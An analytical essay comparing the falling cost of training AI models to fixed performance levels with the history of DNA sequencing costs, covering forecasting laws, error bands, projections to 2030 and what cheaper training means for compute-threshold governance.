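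Some parts of AI training can be improved separately. Chip makers can double the speed of a chip without knowing which network will run on it, while someone else improves the training text, and the two gains multiply. The parts inside the network depend more on each other, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they replaced several at once. The model by McNerney and colleagues therefore fits the combination of chips, text and programs better than it fits the design of the network.

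The model also allows for bottlenecks. If one part is much harder to improve than the rest, it eventually makes up most of the cost and determines how fast the total cost falls. Costs then stay level for long periods and occasionally drop sharply. This resembles drug development, where human trials account for most of the cost, and perhaps sequencing, where the cost fell threefold in a single quarter of 2015 and then barely changed for years.

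### Fast tests and free copies

In the model, progress depends on the number of attempts, so a field that can try more ideas each year should improve faster. Training a GPT-2-level model takes about two hours, and Prime Intellect's AI agents completed about 10,000 training runs of a smaller model. A company testing a brain drug may wait ten years to learn that the drug doesn't work. AI researchers can also test ideas on a small model first, which saves more time if the improvements carry over to larger models.

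Better training methods also cost almost nothing to copy. When Karpathy changed nanochat's training text to ClimbMix, the training time fell by more than a quarter, and he only had to download the new text. A sequencing centre that wants to use a better method usually has to buy new machines and chemicals. This is one reason NHGRI's average cost reached $1,000 five years later than Illumina's announcement suggested.

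The cost of training to GPT-2's level, which fell 590-fold, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Cheaper chip time accounts for a factor of 6.3, or 1.3x a year, so with cheaper chips alone the cost would have fallen about as fast as the cost of sequencing has since 2012. The remaining factor of 94, or 1.9x a year, came from better programs, methods and training text, nearly all of which anyone can now copy.

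Free copying also makes the training cost less important to users, who can download a GPT-2-level model and pay nothing for training. A lower cost of training to GPT-2's level therefore mostly helps people who want to experiment with training. But one person's genome can't replace another's, so a lower sequencing cost saves money every time a laboratory reads a new genome.

Competition may also explain part of the gap. Researchers published most of the methods behind nanochat, so nobody can charge for using them. Illumina faced little competition in sequencing, so it could keep some of the savings. But Nvidia also has a strong position in AI chips, and chip rents rose in early 2026, so AI developers aren't fully protected from weak competition either.

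Human trials and stricter rules have made new drugs more expensive, but regulation is a weaker explanation for the slow fall in gene prices. Laboratories don't need human trials to order a gene or to sequence a genome for research. Carlson attributes the slow fall in gene prices to weak demand.

Research spending doesn't explain the differences well either, at least in the patent data. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a technology, which they treat as a sign of research effort, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in predicted rates. This is a weak test because the predicted rates also come from patents. In AI, individuals and small groups developed some of the cheapest training methods, but they built on years of expensive research by large companies.

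### The digital side of biology

Sequencing depends heavily on digital technology, from the cameras that photograph the DNA to the computers that line up the reads. Manufacturers made sequencing cheaper by reading more pieces of DNA on the same surface, much as chip makers put more transistors on a chip.

Gene editing draws on other technologies just as widely. *Pre-existing technological core and roots for the CRISPR breakthrough* traces the patents behind CRISPR, a gene-editing method. Earlier work on genetic engineering was the most important source, but the patents also draw on ultrasound equipment and osmotic devices.

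It may be more useful to separate the parts of a process that handle information from those that handle physical material than to divide technologies into digital and biological. In sequencing, cameras and computers can read millions of DNA fragments at once, but someone still has to prepare each sample and pay for the chemicals. In brain mapping, software has made proofreading much cheaper, so slicing and imaging the tissue now account for about half the cost. As the information part gets cheaper, the physical part makes up more of the total cost, and further improvements in software save less.

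## How far can these trends be projected?

If the cost of training a model to match GPT-3's multiple-choice scores keeps falling as fast as it has since 2020, it will be about $60 in early 2030. That forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because it is based on only two actual training runs. Similar forecasts for DNA sequencing would have been wrong by far more, first in one direction and then in the other.

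### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters mostly use one of two rules. The generalised form of Moore's law assumes that a cost falls at a constant rate over time:

**cost = starting cost × e^(−r × years)**

A rate r of 0.69 means that the cost halves every year.

Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, replaces time with cumulative production, meaning everything that manufacturers have made so far:

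**cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)**

With a w of 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%.

If production stopped, the cost would keep falling under Moore's law but not under Wright's law. The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every year and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by a steady 20% a year, as it would under Moore's law. In general, if cumulative production grows at a rate g, then r = w × g.

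Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data only and compared its forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast badly, so they dropped it. The forecast error depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the choice of formula.

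Agreement between the two rules is little reason for extra confidence in a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that their errors nearly always have the same sign and a similar size. Periods when production changes abruptly provide better evidence. Singh and colleagues cite a study of American military products in the Second World War, which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

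Wright's law can't be applied directly to the cost of training a GPT-3-level model, because nobody counts how many developers have trained, but it can be applied to chips. In *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators*, Downing (2022) estimated for the investment company ARK Invest that the cost of a given amount of AI chip performance fell 37.5% with each doubling of cumulative output. From 2014 to 2022, the cost fell 48% a year, or by a factor of 1.9. Leaving out a single chip, Nvidia's H100, lowers this to a factor of 1.6 a year, measured up to 2020.

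Downing also forecast that performance costing $11,000 in 2014 would cost five cents in 2030. By his rule, this would require cumulative output to grow about 3.7x a year from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If cumulative output grows at that pace, the cost would fall 1.9x a year under Downing's rule. If output growth slows to 1.5x a year, the cost would fall only 1.3x a year.

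### How the error grows

A forecast also needs an error band. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked one out for Moore's law by treating the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift:

**this year's log cost = last year's log cost − r + a random shock**

Suppose a cost normally halves every year, but a shortage keeps it level for one year. Someone who fits a straight line would expect the cost to return to the line. In a random walk, the lost year is never made up, and the next forecast starts from the higher cost. Shocks therefore accumulate:

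**variance of the forecast error = K² × (h + h² ÷ m)**

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate r. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in r, which has a larger effect the further ahead one forecasts. If r is estimated from six yearly changes, the band for a forecast four years ahead is 2.4 times as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as the band for one year ahead.

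Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model fitted well once they allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs. In forecasts of more than about 11 years, progress tended to be slower than predicted, though they had less data to test this.

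Nagy and colleagues have no category for genomics, but Farmer and Lafond include DNA sequencing, using 13 yearly figures from NHGRI. Sequencing had the fastest fall in cost of all their technologies, at 2.3x a year. It also had the largest shocks, with a K of 0.83, so in a typical year the change in cost differed from the average change by a factor of about 2.3.

### What forecasters would have said about sequencing

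The effect of such shocks is easy to see if one projects the cost of a genome from different dates:

| Date of forecast | Rate assumed | Forecast for | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | 1.5x a year, as since 2001 | July 2011 | $1.75 million | $10,500 |
| July 2011 | 5.4x a year, as since 2007 | May 2022 | A hundredth of a cent | $525 |
| Late 2013 | 2.3x a year, Farmer and Lafond's rate | May 2022 | About $4 | $525 |

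The 2007 forecast does not account for the switch to massively parallel sequencing, and the 2011 forecast assumes that the effects of that switch will last. The 2013 forecast averages years when costs fell quickly with years when they fell slowly, but it is still wrong by a factor of more than 100.

Farmer and Lafond's method would at least have shown how uncertain the 2013 forecast was. Its 95% band runs from about a tenth of a cent to nearly $15,000. The actual cost falls within that band, but a laboratory could hardly have used such a wide range to plan a budget.

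### A GPT-3-level model in 2030

The same method can forecast the cost of training to GPT-3's level. Estimating r requires only the first and last costs. The midpoint of each cost range, on a logarithmic scale, is $7.4 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and $7,000 for CloverLM in early 2026. The cost therefore fell 3.3x a year, which makes r 1.2. At that rate, the cost would fall to $58 after four more years.

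K is harder to estimate because the series has too few points. OPT-175B was a weaker copy of GPT-3, and MosaicML's $450,000 was only a projection. That leaves two completed runs, and the cost of the first is an outside estimate, so K has to be estimated from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and fitted both a straight line and a power curve to this relationship. For an r of 1.2, the curve gives a K of 0.58 and the line gives 0.93. Both values are extrapolations, since even sequencing had an r of only 0.84.

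The bands below allow for runs of good and bad years:

| Size of shocks (K) | Central forecast for early 2030 | Two-thirds band | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | $58 | $9–$380 | $1.40–$2,400 |
| 0.93 | $58 | $3–$1,200 | $0.14–$23,000 |

With the larger shocks, the 95% band even includes a cost more than three times today's.

The forecast can also project compute and chip prices separately. If the compute needed falls 1.5x to 2x a year, as actual training runs suggest, and chips become cheaper by Epoch AI's figure of 1.49x a year, the cost in 2030 would be $90–$280. This seems a safer central range than $58 because it doesn't assume that developers will find another one-time saving like Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and text.

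The random-walk method can also estimate the chance that one technology's cost will fall further than another's. Suppose sequencing costs fall 1.3x to 1.8x a year, with the shocks that Farmer and Lafond measured, and that the two fields' shocks are independent. The cost of training to GPT-3's level then has roughly a 75% to 90% chance of falling further by 2030 than the cost of sequencing a genome.

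### ARK's forecast

In its *Big Ideas 2023* report, ARK Invest estimated that training a model to GPT-3's level cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, and forecast that the cost would keep falling 70% a year through 2030. At that rate, a 3.3-fold drop each year, it would reach about $30 in 2030.

At ARK's rate of decline, the $450,000 cost that MosaicML announced in September 2022 would fall to about $6,700 by early 2026. This is within the range of CloverLM's cost, $4,600 to $10,700. Counting four full years instead lowers the forecast to $3,600, a little below that range. Either result is good for a forecast that covered a fall of 70-fold or more.

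The success of ARK's forecast depends on counting CloverLM as a GPT-3-level model. Suppose, as in the hypothetical case earlier, that a model that also matched GPT-3 on recalling facts and completing passages cost $50,000 to $100,000 to train. ARK's forecast would then be too low by a factor of 7 to 15.

ARK has published several rates, only one of which projected costs accurately. In 2022, ARK Invest expected the cost of training a neural network to halve every nine months through 2030, or fall 2.5x a year, with about half of the fall coming from hardware and half from software and model design. Applied to GPT-3's $4.6 million, that rate gives about $22,000 for early 2026, which is two to five times too high. By March 2026, ARK had raised its rate to a 75% fall each year, or 4x, according to ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030*. Applied to MosaicML's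 price, that rate would have given about $3,500 in early 2026, less than CloverLM's lowest estimate.

ARK also has a financial interest in optimistic forecasts, because it invests in companies that would benefit from the growth it predicts. Fortune (2023) reports that Wright's law is the basis for much of *Big Ideas 2023*, which also predicted that the market value of "disruptive innovation platforms" would grow from $13 trillion to $200 trillion by 2030. ARK's GPT-3 forecast still did well, but one success over three and a half years is weak evidence about how its forecasts will do over the next four.

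### What could bend the curve

A shortage of chips mostly delays the fall in training costs. The cost of training a model to GPT-3's performance falls 3.3x a year, so a doubling of chip rents delays the decline by about seven months. H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. A memory shortage would have a similar effect, since AI chips can't work without memory.

The supply of computing power is still growing fast. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But rents can rise if demand grows faster than supply. If the price of a FLOP stayed level until 2030 and the compute needed kept falling 1.9x a year, training to GPT-3's level would cost about $540 instead of $58.

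The limits on number formats are more permanent. In Downing's list, the shortest format on Nvidia's main AI chip went from 32 bits in 2014 to 16 in 2016 and 8 in 2022. CloverLM used 4. Developers have halved the length three times and can halve it at most twice more. Nobody knows whether large models would train well at 2 bits or 1. The move from 16 bits to 4 may account for up to a factor of four in the 10- to 24-fold fall in the price of a FLOP since GPT-3. Without that factor, the price would have fallen only 1.2x to 1.4x a year. Utilisation can't rise much further either.

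Cheap training also depends on stronger models, which developers use to choose or write training text. If leading companies stopped releasing such models, or prevented others from training on their outputs, progress would slow. This would matter less for GPT-3's level than for levels that only the newest models have reached, because the models and text needed to reach GPT-3's level are already public.

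The cost of training AI to a fixed performance level could also start falling faster, as the cost of sequencing did when laboratories changed their method. A forecaster could not have predicted the faster fall in sequencing costs from the data before July 2007. A new network design as important as the Transformer, or AI agents that get much better at finding training methods, could have the same effect on AI training costs.

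### Who could train a $100 million model

The choice of efficiency rate has a large effect on how soon other people can afford a given model. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a final training run today, and chips become cheaper by 1.49x a year. The table shows how long it takes for the same level to reach lower prices:

| Cost of the final run | Compute needed falls 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
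|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.9 years | 1.5 years | 10 months |
| $1 million | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |
| $100,000 | 8.6 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| $10,000 | 11.5 years | 6.2 years | 3.4 years |

A well-funded start-up might pay $10 million, a university laboratory $1 million and a determined individual $10,000. The cost would fall to the individual's budget in the late 2030s at the low rate, or in about four years at the high rate. The 10x column is doubtful beyond the first year or so. All three columns exclude the cost of failed runs, experiments and salaries.

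More people could also become able to train a model to an old performance level even as fewer can afford to train one at the frontier. Epoch AI expects frontier training costs, now growing 3.5x a year, to keep growing at that rate through 2030. If the $100 million run was at the frontier, a frontier run three years later would cost about $4.3 billion, while matching the old run's performance would cost $9 million at the low efficiency rate.

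### Compute thresholds

As the compute needed to reach a given performance level falls, it becomes harder for governments to control AI by limiting the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international agreement that would ban runs above a set number of FLOP. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and send new chips only there. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, focuses on training because it is easier to control than use. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

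Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x to 60x a year. As this requirement falls, governments would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds, and dangerous models could eventually be trained on groups of chips too small to monitor. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model. He considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse, and argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also require restrictions on AI research.

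He doesn't calculate how long a threshold would last, but a rough example is possible. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. A machine like CloverLM's, with eight B300 chips, could do about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, or 300 times less. If its owner can't get newer chips, the time until that machine is enough depends only on the efficiency rate:

| Compute needed falls | Time until one eight-chip machine is enough |
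|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 14 years |
| 3x a year | 5.2 years |
| 10x a year | 2.5 years |
| 60x a year | 1.4 years |

Barnett's range probably understates how long thresholds would last under a ban. The highest rates measure how quickly developers catch up with an existing model, often with the help of its outputs. If the ban worked, there would be no dangerous model to copy. Part of past efficiency gains also came from growing training runs, and a ban would stop that growth. Forethought's estimate for progress at constant compute was only 1.9x a year.

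If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell more slowly, governments would have more time, but they would still have to choose how fast to lower their thresholds before knowing the right rate. For example, if a government lowered its threshold by a factor of 1.5 a year while the compute needed fell by a factor of 3, after five years it would be allowing training runs 32 times too large. Barnett also warns that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress without any large training runs.
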